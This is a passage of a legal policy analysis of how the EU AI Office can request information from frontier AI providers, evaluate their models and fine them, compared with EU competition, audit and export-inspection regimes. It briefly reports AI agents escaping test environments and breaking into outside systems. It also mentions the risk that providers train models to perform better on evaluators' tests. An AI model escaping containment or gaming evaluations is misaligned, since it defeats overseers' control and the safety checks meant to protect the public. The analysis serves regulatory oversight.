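Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and answers but not interviews. The company's authorised representatives or lawyers reply for it, and the company remains responsible for its lawyers' mistakes. An engineer who disagrees with the official answer has no part in the reply, whereas an NRC inspector could speak to her in private. The engineer could still use the whistleblower tool that, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has launched.

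The first requests probably date from 24 August 2026. That date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and deals with the recipients. A legal note on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

The AI Office sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the first set went to about 10 companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's note reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, but that is probably the total, since a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives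 the same figure for all the requests. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received requests.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies answered and that the AI Office was analysing their replies by 9 November. The Commission has therefore not yet had to decide what to do about a leading developer that does not reply.

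### Does a "simple request" bind the provider?

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase has a settled meaning in EU competition law, where a company may decline a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. If the same rule applied here, OpenAI and Anthropic could have ignored the letters.

Article 75a of the AI Act, which the EU added in July 2026, gives the AI Office powers over certain AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, as opposed to the models inside them. The unofficial copy in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* distinguishes a simple request from a request by decision. With a simple request, the AI Office must tell the company that it does not have to reply, though a false reply can bring a fine.

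Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request". A request under Article 91 is therefore binding. Mondaq's note also treats these requests as legally binding, unlike simple requests about AI systems.

A provider that refused a request for information could still argue that it had no fair warning of a fine. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn the recipient about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for failing to answer, whereas a request for access to a model must mention the fines for failing to provide access. Article 101 is clear enough that this argument would probably fail.

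The other argument depends on the wording of letters that the Commission has not published. If the Commission told recipients that they could choose whether to reply, as it must in a simple request under Article 75a, a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine against a company that relied on that statement. Each letter has to state its legal basis, so its recipient should be able to tell whether a reply was required. The Commission could avoid the argument in future by dropping the word "simple".

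### What an evaluation can reach

In May 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission depended on companies to offer access voluntarily. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Article 92 now lets the Commission demand access to a model so that it can conduct its own evaluation.

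The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office may check the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and it may investigate systemic risks at EU level from the most capable models, in particular after the scientific panel sends it a formal alert. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office can act without an alert. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

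A provider can't rule out an evaluation by sending vague answers, because an inadequate reply is itself a ground for one. But the AI Office doesn't have to evaluate any model. The Act sets no inspection schedule like the one for US mines, so a provider might never receive a request for access.

The Act mentions only two forms of access, source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, adds several more. The Commission may ask for access to the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and is not limited to those levels.

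Evaluators can learn different things from each form of access. Through an API, they see roughly what a customer sees, including any filter that blocks dangerous answers. With the weights, they could retrain the model to find out what it can do without its safeguards. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check whether they are testing the same model that customers use.

US nuclear plants have a similar employee standard, but a reactor operator must give resident inspectors employee-equivalent access at all times. An AI provider must give it only if the Commission asks for it in a formal decision, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A formal decision takes longer, but it sets out the means, conditions and deadline, so the provider and a court can see what the Commission has demanded. That should make the access easier to defend than an open-ended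 right to go wherever staff can go.

The regulation also forbids providers that grant access from imposing technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes, because at one answer a minute, a test of 50,000 questions would take almost five weeks. Files that don't open count as not received. These rules are binding, unlike the FDA's guidance on similar tactics.

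### Testing without the provider watching

The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. An API provider can normally see every question a user sends. If it read the evaluators' questions, it could work out what they suspected and might train the model to do better on those tests. The rule serves a similar purpose to the NRC's requirement for a private office and its ban on announcing inspectors.

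Switching off logs also carries a risk, because security staff rely on them to notice theft. A provider without them may be unable to tell whether someone used an evaluator's account to copy the weights. The regulation permits a demand to switch them off only "to the extent necessary", so a reasonable compromise might be for the Commission, or a third party, to keep a log that the provider can't read unless there is a security breach. The regulation neither requires this nor rules it out.

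The Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations for it. It may choose them from a list it draws up after an open call, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with *any* provider over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

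This could rule out many of the people best able to do the work, because organisations that test frontier models often do so under contract with the developers. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but doesn't make them an automatic bar. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin and the AI Office's own unit for the riskiest models as small. It cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With too few people, the AI Office could have the right to examine a model's weights but no one available to do it.

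### Protecting what the Commission learns

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep confidential what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts have the same duties under the implementing regulation. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements, and it may end the appointment if these prove inadequate.

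Once the Commission starts proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may ask companies to mark the business secrets in their documents. If a company doesn't, the Commission may assume the documents contain none. The Commission can still disclose information over a company's objection, for example because of an overriding interest, but it must first notify the company and then wait at least a week.

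The accused provider has a right to see the Commission's file, which may contain other companies' secrets. In principle, only outside lawyers and experts whom the provider has named in advance may see the unredacted documents. If one of them takes a job with the provider or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission.

These rules work well for documents, but weights are harder to protect. A legal duty of confidentiality deters officials from publishing a secret and gives the company a claim if they do, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a poorly defended computer. According to The Decoder, a journalist asked the Commission in May whether it was preparing safeguards against this, and its spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

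Article 92 doesn't specify where evaluators should examine the weights. They would create fewer new targets for theft if they used the provider's own machines and took no copy away. The Commission has to set the conditions in each decision, so a provider worried about its weights has good reason to raise the location early. But under the regulation, the provider could not use security as a pretext for constraints that seriously impede the evaluation.

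### Measures and fines

If the Commission is dissatisfied with what it finds, it can ask a provider under *Article 93* to take steps to comply with its basic duties. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. During talks with the AI Office, a provider of a model with systemic risk can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

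The Act calls these measures "requests", but the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a cap of 1 percent or €7.5 million for the refusals, but Article 101 contains no lower cap.

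The cap for a provider with a turnover of T is:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is 3 percent, or €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the cap only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, takes turnover to mean that of the whole group, so a developer owned by a large technology company could face a much higher cap than its own turnover would imply. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

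The €600 million cap is a large sum, but at 3 percent of annual turnover it equals only about 11 days of the provider's sales. The Act bases the cap on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the provider's turnover tripled to €60 billion this year, the cap would still be €600 million, or less than four days of its current sales. A provider that expected an evaluation to cost it more than the cap could gain by refusing.

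The cap does not rise with the length of the refusal, either. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", fines that build up until a company complies, but only in a sentence about how to set the amount. The implementing regulation mentions them too, but neither text sets a rate. The Commission could probably send a new request and fine a second refusal separately, since nothing in Article 101 forbids it, but that would take another round of proceedings.

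To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and give it at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. In setting the fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the conduct and any commitments the provider has made. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. The Commission doesn't have to sue first or persuade a jury, as a US agency might have to, but a provider could still delay an evaluation for many months before being fined.

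### Could refusal alone take a model off the market?

The AI Act has no equivalent of the sales bar in US drug law, though the Commission has two possible ways to reach a similar result.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate". Unlike a request to reduce a systemic risk, this measure doesn't expressly depend on a completed evaluation. This matters because a provider that refuses access prevents the evaluation that could raise a concern. The Commission could argue that withdrawal is necessary when nobody outside the company can check the model. But if the provider ignored the request, its model would not automatically become illegal to sell, the way a drug would. The provider would face a fine, under the same 3 percent cap that applies to refusing access.

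Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may also order interim measures against a provider under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find on first examination (prima facie) that the provider has infringed the Act.

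A refusal would probably meet the infringement requirement, because Article 92 obliges providers to grant the access that the Commission requests, and breaking a duty in the Act infringes it in the ordinary sense of the word. A provider could object, though weakly, that Article 101 lists infringing "the relevant provisions" separately from failing to give access, which might imply that a refusal is not an infringement.

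Urgency is harder to establish, because a company that refuses inspection might be hiding a dangerous capability, afraid of a leak or simply resentful. The Commission could reply that the Act already classes these models as carrying systemic risk and that the refusal prevents anyone from ruling out serious damage. But if that were enough, every refusal by a leading developer would count as urgent, and the condition would exclude almost nothing.

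Refusal alone would probably not justify an interim ban, but refusal combined with other evidence might. The Commission could cite an alert from the scientific panel, a recent incident, or the provider's own report that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The FDA also had to combine refusal with other evidence until Congress made refusal sufficient in 2012. The EU would need a similar amendment for refusal to be enough on its own.

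A provider could also challenge the interim power itself, arguing that a power to ban a product is too important for the Commission to create in an implementing regulation, which is supposed to carry out a law without adding to it. The AI Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but its provisions on supervising model providers don't mention interim measures, and the regulation's preamble doesn't explain the power. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a model's withdrawal and that the regulation merely provides for urgent cases. No court has ruled on this, so the Commission would take a legal risk the first time it used the power.

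An interim ban would also have limited effect. It could stop a provider from offering a model in the EU, but the provider could still use the model internally and sell it elsewhere. The ban would cut off European customers who had built products on the model, so the Commission might hesitate to impose it.

### Entering a provider's offices

The Commission's powers over AI models don't include a right of entry. It can demand access to a model's hosting infrastructure, but it could probably use that access remotely, and the rules for model providers don't mention entering a building.

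Article 75a gives the AI Office a right of entry for the AI systems it supervises. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would cover a chatbot made by the model's developer. Officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its books and data, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or records during the inspection. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

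If a company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help and can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission for this help, the AI Office must apply for it, and may do so in advance. The judge checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The procedure is somewhat like that for a US administrative warrant.

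The financial penalty is less clear. Article 75a refers to the fines in Article 99(5), which Mondaq's note gives as up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These fines may not cover a company that refuses entry, since it may not have supplied any information. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the July amendment also allows periodic penalty payments, which would suit a continuing refusal better.

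This right of entry is of limited use for supervising frontier developers. It covers premises "located in the Union", while OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their development in the United States. Officials in a European office could examine data on any medium, which might include files that staff there can open from servers abroad, but a company could limit that access. The right also exists to enforce the rules on AI systems, so an official checking a chatbot's compliance could not simply turn the visit into an evaluation of the next model. However, Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it finds for the purposes of the Act as a whole.

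### Models that are not yet on the market

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

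On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about such incidents. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. According to ECO, the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

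It is disputed whether the Act covers incidents like these. The question came to prominence in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026), which Hardwareluxx summarised. Specialists think the Act does not apply because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A Commission official argued that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

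The Act's wording supports the specialists. Its definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The scope clause also refers to providers that place models on the market. Neither makes an exception for a test that goes wrong. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is hard to describe as such a test, since the developer meant to keep the model isolated.

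The Commission has a better argument than the one the official gave. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping, and a developer that uses a finished model every day to write its product code is arguably doing none of these. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service" and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps to run a commercial chatbot might fail that test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act. The Commission could add that some duties begin during development, since a provider must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

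The opposing view is still strong, because a recital can help a court interpret the Act but can't extend it beyond the wording of its articles, and a model used only by the company's own staff is not obviously "on the market". The specialists are probably right about a prototype in a test, which fits the exclusion almost exactly, but the outcome is much less certain for a finished model that a company uses internally for a long time.

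The Commission may not need to win this argument to get answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in the EU, and Article 91 lets the Commission request information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. If the models involved in an incident were already on sale, or the same security measures protect the models that are, questions about the incident would be relevant to duties that undoubtedly apply. A provider could more easily resist a request for access to an unreleased prototype, because Article 92 gives access only to a "general-purpose AI model", and the provider could claim that the prototype didn't meet the definition.

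### Outside evaluators inside the lab

The AI Office is also considering more continuous access through embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments by qualified independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On 27 November 2026, the Office invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

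This goes further than Article 92. The Commission can already demand the same access to a model that employees have, but the Act doesn't let it place someone inside the company for months to talk to staff. The description also includes internal models, whose legal status is disputed.

The questions in the call show how much remains undecided. One is which materials evaluators might need, with suggestions including training data, internal deployment logs, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. Others are how long evaluators should stay, who should settle disputes about widening an assessment, on what grounds a provider might delay or redact a report, and whether evaluators should be free to publish what access the provider refused. Publishing refusals would penalize them without a court, but it would work only on companies that care about their reputation.

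The workshop could influence existing duties, though it creates no new ones. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. If experts and the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art, a provider that admitted no outsiders would find it harder to show that its testing was adequate. A provider could contest this indirect route to access by showing that other methods work equally well.

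In October 2026, Hungary proposed placing an EU safety team inside the labs. Article 92 would not support a permanent team, because every evaluation needs one of the two grounds and a stated purpose. The EU also has no power to enter American offices. It could make admitting the team a condition of selling models in the EU, as US law makes inspection a condition of running a reactor, but this would require amending the AI Act. A developer might then accept the team, or keep its newest models out of Europe and continue to use them at home.

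## Have penalties for refusing inspection produced access elsewhere?

The European Commission has not yet fined an AI provider for refusing access, so the available evidence comes from older inspection laws. The Commission has fined several companies for obstructing competition inspections. The US Congress threatened to stop trading in the shares of Chinese companies unless American inspectors could examine their auditors. The US Commerce Department restricts exports to foreign companies when it can't check how they use American technology. Inspectors gained access under all of these laws, but the penalties may not be the only reason.

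### Fines for obstructing EU competition inspections

The European Commission investigates cartels and other breaches of competition law under Regulation 1/2003. Article 20 lets its officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff about facts and documents, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. They usually arrive unannounced. A company must submit to any inspection the Commission has ordered by formal decision. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) calls this a duty of "active cooperation", which means making available all information on the subject of the investigation.

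Under Article 23, the Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for refusing an inspection, producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers or breaking a seal. Article 24 adds periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company continues to refuse. If it still resists, the member state must help the officials get in, with police if necessary.

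In May 2006 officials inspected the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company. They left documents overnight in a locked room and sealed it with stickers that would show the word "void" if removed. When they came back the next day, the seal was broken. According to Out-Law News (2010), 20 other keys to the room were in circulation.

In January 2008 the European Commission fined E.ON €38 million, the Commission's first fine for a broken seal. E.ON blamed vibrations, an aggressive cleaning product and the age of the seal, according to Mondaq's *Court of Justice of the European Union Upholds EUR 38 Million Fines*. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had opened the sealed door or taken a document. The EU's General Court held that E.ON had to take all necessary measures to prevent tampering and had at the very least been negligent, as Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38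 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* reports. E.ON lost its last appeal in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), six and a half years after the inspection.

In November 2009, officials inspecting the Czech energy group EPH told the company to block the email accounts of several senior people so that only the inspectors could open them. Someone unblocked one account, and the company diverted incoming messages away from others. In March 2012 the Commission fined EPH and a related company €2.5 million for this.

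In March 2023 officials inspected several fragrance makers suspected of colluding on prices. At International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) they examined employees' phones and found that a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The employee deleted them after learning of the inspection, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). The Commission fined IFF €15.9 million in June 2024, after reducing the amount because the company cooperated fully, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *IFF fined €15.9m by the EC for “obstructing” antitrust raid* (2024).

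These fines are small for companies of this size. E.ON's was about 0.14 percent of its annual turnover, according to EUbusiness, although the law allowed a fine seven times as large. The fine for taking part in a cartel can reach 10 percent of turnover. If destroying some messages lowers the chance of a 10 percent fine by 5 percentage points, the company saves 0.5 percent of turnover on average, more than three times what E.ON paid.

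All three companies nevertheless let the officials in, and obstructed them only once they were inside. The threat of a 1 percent fine probably explains only part of this. A company that locked its doors would expect the police to come. The Commission can also raise a cartel fine because of obstruction. In 2007 it added 30 percent to Sony's fine for fixing the price of videotape, because one employee had refused to answer questions during the inspection and another had shredded documents.

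The Commission also offers immunity from fines to the first cartel member to confess. A company that deletes its copy of an incriminating message therefore risks a rival handing over another copy. An AI developer that deleted an internal test result would rarely face this risk, because no competitor would have a copy. The known cases also can't show how often obstruction works, since a deletion that nobody notices never leads to a fine.

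### What the Commission can do to AI providers

In 2022 the EU gave the Commission similar inspection powers over the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, officials may enter a provider's premises and require explanations of its algorithms, IT systems and data handling. They may bring outside auditors or experts. The AI Act gives the Commission deeper access to model providers' technology but no right to enter their premises.

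| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Question staff during a visit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seal rooms or records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demand documents and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | Only through records and explanations | Algorithms and IT systems | The model, including its weights and source code |
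| Maximum fine for refusal | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Payments for each day of refusal | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Possible, but no rate set |

The AI Act's fine for refusal is three times as high as in the other two laws, but their daily payments could eventually cost more. At 5 percent of average daily turnover, the payments would equal the AI Act's 3 percent maximum after 219 days. A company that held out for a year would lose more under competition law. The right of entry in Article 75a of the AI Act covers finished AI systems, so it doesn't fill the gap for models.

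The Commission's power to demand answers also has a limit. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company objected to the Commission's questions in a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice ruled that the Commission can compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but cannot compel it to admit one.

The Court based this limit on the rights of defence, a general principle of EU law, so it would probably bind the AI Office too. The Office could require a developer to list every time a model escaped its test environment and to supply the logs, but it probably could not require the developer to admit that its security had fallen short of Article 55.

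### Chinese auditors and the threat of a trading ban

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years Chinese authorities kept it from inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Investors in US-listed Chinese companies had to rely on audits that no American regulator could check.

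The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban US trading in companies if a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from completely inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. Congress has since shortened the period to two years. The penalty falls on the listed company, even though the company has not refused anything and can't order its government to allow inspections.

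The PCAOB found in 2021 that Chinese authorities were obstructing it, which started the clock. On 26 August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the three criteria that it used to judge whether its access was complete:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
2. Its inspectors see the complete audit papers and can keep the information they need.
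3. They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined eight of their audits. To test the agreement, they included kinds that China had previously put off limits, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises. According to Enoch Yiu of the *South China Morning Post*, Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. The PCAOB reported that the authorities had withheld nothing, and on 15 December it withdrew its findings of obstruction. That removed the threat of a ban from about 170 companies.

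Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems* reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB expected to report such deficiencies in about 40 percent of all the audits it reviewed that year. If the Chinese audits had been no worse than that, the chance of finding at least seven of the eight deficient would have been below 1 percent.

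However, the eight audits were not a random sample, because the PCAOB considers risk when choosing audits. CNN (2023) also reported that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called high rates "not unexpected" in places being inspected for the first time. Still, the results are good evidence that the access was real, because inspectors who saw only what the authorities wanted them to see would probably have found less.

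Williams said in a PCAOB statement (2022) that the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She ran the agency that gained from the law, but the timing supports her claim. Negotiations had gone on for more than a decade, according to Rappler (2023), and the agreement came 20 months after the Act.

China's economy was also slowing in 2022, and the shares of its technology companies had fallen steeply, so Beijing had more reason than usual to protect their access to foreign capital. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. These were among the most sensitive companies, and their departure probably made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, because American inspectors would have less reason to ask for their future audits.

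Other companies have left since. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a US research group, counts at least 13 voluntary departures in *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025). It reports that the total value of US-listed Chinese companies fell from $2.1 trillion to $1.09 trillion by March 2025. Falling share prices and Beijing's own restrictions on foreign listings probably account for much of the decline, so it overstates the Act's effect.

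The extent of the access is still disputed. A PCAOB board member said in a statement on the 2026 budget that inspectors had covered every Chinese and Hong Kong firm currently auditing US-listed companies. In a letter released by Senator Rick Scott's office (2025), Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access and withhold some kinds of information. According to the SEC's explanation, quoted by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, the agreement does not allow withholding or redaction "for any reason". But the Committee found little public information about how much access the inspectors have actually had.

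Four years after the agreement, inspectors were still working in China, and US officials were still checking whether the arrangement was sound. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether they had "robust access" in China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days on the mainland, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes it as the first visit there by a head of the agency.

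### Checks on exported technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive technology. Its officials travel abroad to carry out end-use checks, which examine whether a buyer is genuine and uses the goods as promised. They have no authority on foreign soil, so they need the host government's agreement. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's Ministry of Commerce routinely constrained the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

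On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced deadlines after which a blocked check would lead to trade restrictions, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) explains. If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions to supply the company, which must also sign a statement about how it will use the goods. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, and exporters then need a licence that BIS often refuses.

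BIS applies the policy whether the company or its government blocked the check, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*. On the day it announced the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and removed nine others. The second 60-day period began immediately for companies already on the list, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended in early December.

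The first results came that month, when BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks with the Chinese government's cooperation. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had not allowed checks. BIS also added YMTC to the Entity List, but it cited the risk that YMTC would pass American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, two restricted Chinese companies, so the case is weak evidence about refusals. In August 2023 BIS removed another 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List, days before the Commerce Secretary visited Beijing.

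China and Russia responded differently to the same deadline. Chinese companies still bought a great deal of American technology and had a lot to lose. Russia already faced sweeping export restrictions over its invasion of Ukraine, so one more listing made little difference. Diplomacy may also explain some of China's cooperation, since both governments wanted the 2023 visit to go well. BIS also announced broad new restrictions on chip exports to China on the same day as the policy, giving Chinese companies another reason to keep whatever access they had.

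The policy also has a weakness, because a check can meet the deadline without letting officials see enough. If a ministry allows a half-day visit on the 59th day, the company may avoid the list although the inspectors have learned little. The PCAOB guarded against this by defining complete access and testing it on the audits that China was most likely to protect.

### Is losing a market a stronger threat than a fine?

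The threat of losing a market probably influences a company more than a fine does, if the company needs that market. These regimes do not allow a clean comparison, because they started from different positions. Commission officials can call on the police to get in, so the Commission's fines mainly discourage tampering once an inspection is under way. The PCAOB and BIS could not call on the police in China, and the threat of exclusion helped them gain access that years of requests had not.

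The AI Office would have no police to call on in California either. Its fines could discourage misleading answers. But to get access to a model, it would depend on the developer's wish to keep selling in the EU, just as the FDA depends on companies' wish to keep selling in the US when it uses import alerts.

A trading ban can also drive away the companies that inspectors most want to examine. A company that will not share its secrets, such as a state-owned oil producer, can give up its listing instead. If an AI developer kept its newest models out of Europe, inspectors would have access only to its older models, which worry them least.

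The threat of a trading ban, like the threat of a bar on an essential medicine, can be hard to believe because carrying it out also hurts people at home. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites an estimate that American investors held about $620 billion in US-listed Chinese shares. Congress dealt with this problem by making the ban mandatory once the PCAOB had found obstruction for the required number of years. Officials could still argue about that finding, but the SEC could not then decline to impose the ban because it would be too expensive.

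Export listings depend more on officials' judgment. Mondaq's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Department had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List. The report came a month after President Trump's visit to Beijing. The planned listings may not have been a response to blocked checks, but a foreign ministry that sees listings delayed during trade talks has less reason to fear the next deadline.

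### When a foreign government refuses

A company can't comply with an inspection that its own government forbids. Penalizing the company may still work, but only if the government cares enough about the company's losses to change its policy. China's government apparently cared enough, but Russia's did not. The penalty also gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the inspection, which it might not do if the regulator excused it.

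Access gained this way still depends on the foreign government. China's securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear before the PCAOB, and Chinese authorities handed over the documents. They could stop cooperating over an unrelated dispute, and the PCAOB would then have to make a new finding and wait out the two-year period. A sales bar on drugs can take effect much faster, but it would leave no time to negotiate with a government.

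The AI Act has no rule for what happens if the Chinese or US government forbids a developer, on national security grounds, to show its model weights to European officials. If the Commission tried to fine the developer for intentionally refusing access, the developer would answer that it was obeying the law at home. The US audit law avoids that argument because its ban depends on whether inspectors had access, regardless of who was at fault.

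Europe would also have less leverage over Washington than Washington had over Beijing. The US government would weigh a few developers' European sales against the risk of exposing some of the country's most sensitive technology, and it could retaliate against European exports. It might be more willing to let evaluators examine the weights on the developer's own machines in the United States. The audit agreement included a similar compromise. American inspectors first worked in Hong Kong, outside the mainland but under Beijing's control, and chose for themselves which audits to see.

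## Who has access to US frontier labs today, and what would pending bills add?

The US has no federal right of entry to frontier AI labs, so outsiders depend on weaker kinds of access. State laws require the largest companies to submit reports, federal agencies can demand documents, and outside evaluators work inside the companies by invitation. Several proposals in Congress would go further, but most are clearer about when the government could block a dangerous model than about what would happen to a company that refused inspection.

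### What state laws require

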